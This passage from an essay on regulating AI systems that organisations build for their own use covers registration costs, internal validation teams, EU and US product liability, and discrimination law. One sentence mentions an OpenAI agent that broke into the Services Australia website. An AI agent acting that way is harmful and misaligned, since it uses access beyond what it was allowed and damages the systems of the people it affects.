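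For the employer, a light version of the duties might keep the training data checks, documentation and accuracy tests but drop formal quality management. On the 2021 figures, that would cost about €18,000 a year, roughly a sixth of the lowest estimate for the full duties. Registration would add almost nothing. Renda and colleagues assumed a fee of €200 per system, and the Commission later estimated €100 per company for two and a half hours of work.

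Businesses have nevertheless complained about registration. When the Commission proposed to drop it for systems that are exempt because they perform minor tasks, it estimated that the change would save at most €148,500 a year across the EU. Companies probably mind the attention more than the paperwork, since journalists, lawyers and regulators can use the entries to decide where to look.

A more serious complaint is that registering a tool does not reveal its faults, and a careless builder may not register at all. Adding the latest test results for each group of applicants would make an entry far more useful. Failing to register would at least be easy to prove once someone discovered the tool, unlike failing to take reasonable care.

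### Independent checks inside the organization

Large banks already have their own staff validate their models. Stix and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, in which one team would supervise internal models day to day and a board would oversee decisions about their use. Before staff start using a model, the company would also tell the government what the model can do and how it was tested. They suggest that the government could help with energy supplies and security in return.

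Such checks are cheap compared with formal quality management. A validator who spends a month on a model costs about €6,400 at €40 an hour. The validator can also see everything, including trade secrets that companies don't want to share with outsiders.

JPMorgan's reviewers were independent too, and they approved a faulty model that important traders wanted. Expecting someone outside the bank to read their report soon would probably have helped them more than greater formal independence, which would have made little difference. For an ordinary employer, that reader could be an authority entitled to request the report at any time, or the public if the employer had to publish a summary. Under the arrangement Stix and colleagues propose, the government would be the outside reader, but only if companies agree to it.

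### Paying for harm afterwards

The law could also drop most duties and make builders pay for the harm they cause. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when builders know more about the risks than regulators do, and badly when builders can't afford the damages or are unlikely to be sued. An employer knows its own hiring model well, but the applicants it wrongly rejects are very unlikely to sue.

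The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends product liability to own-use builders. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

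Suppose a private hospital's own sepsis model fails to raise an alarm and a patient dies. Every such model misses some cases, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. But if the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the hospital to disclose its records. The court presumes a defect if the hospital refuses, or if the family shows that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the hospital controlled the software, it also can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault.

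Liability is a poor substitute for safety duties because a victim's case can depend on those duties. If the law exempts own-use builders from a safety requirement, a victim can't use a breach of that requirement as evidence. If the builder never had to keep test records, it may have little to disclose.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination in itself |
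| Damage to property, unless people use it only for work | A lost job, loan or benefit, if there is no injury or damage to property or data |
| Loss of data, unless people use it for work | Losses of companies and public bodies |

The rejected applicant therefore has no claim under it. Services Australia would also have had no claim under such a law after OpenAI's agent broke into its website, because only natural persons can claim.

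Public bodies may escape liability altogether. A builder is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and "putting into service" means first use "in the course of a commercial activity". A benefits agency that scores applications is probably not engaged in commercial activity. The position of public hospitals is less certain. In *Veedfald* (2001), a fluid that a Danish public hospital had made for transplants within the same health authority ruined a donated kidney. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the authority could be liable under the earlier directive, although it had sold nothing and taxpayers funded the treatment. The new directive is worded differently, so courts will have to decide whether that reasoning still holds.

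American product liability generally applies only to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, which normally excludes an employer or hospital that uses its software only internally. Someone injured by the software can sue for negligence instead, but must show that the builder failed to take reasonable care. That is hard without the builder's records, though a lawsuit can force the builder to disclose them. Negligence law also generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, such as missing out on a job.

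Discrimination law fits the applicant's case better. In the United States, for example, she can challenge a selection method that disproportionately excludes women without proving that the employer intended to exclude them. The employer must then show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The same rules apply whether the employer bought the tool or built it. A presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves most enforcement to private plaintiffs.

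In Europe, the new directive leaves claims under discrimination, data protection and negligence law in place. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. An applicant who suspects that an employer's own model wronged her must therefore rely on national rules to get the evidence, and she first has to find out that the model exists.
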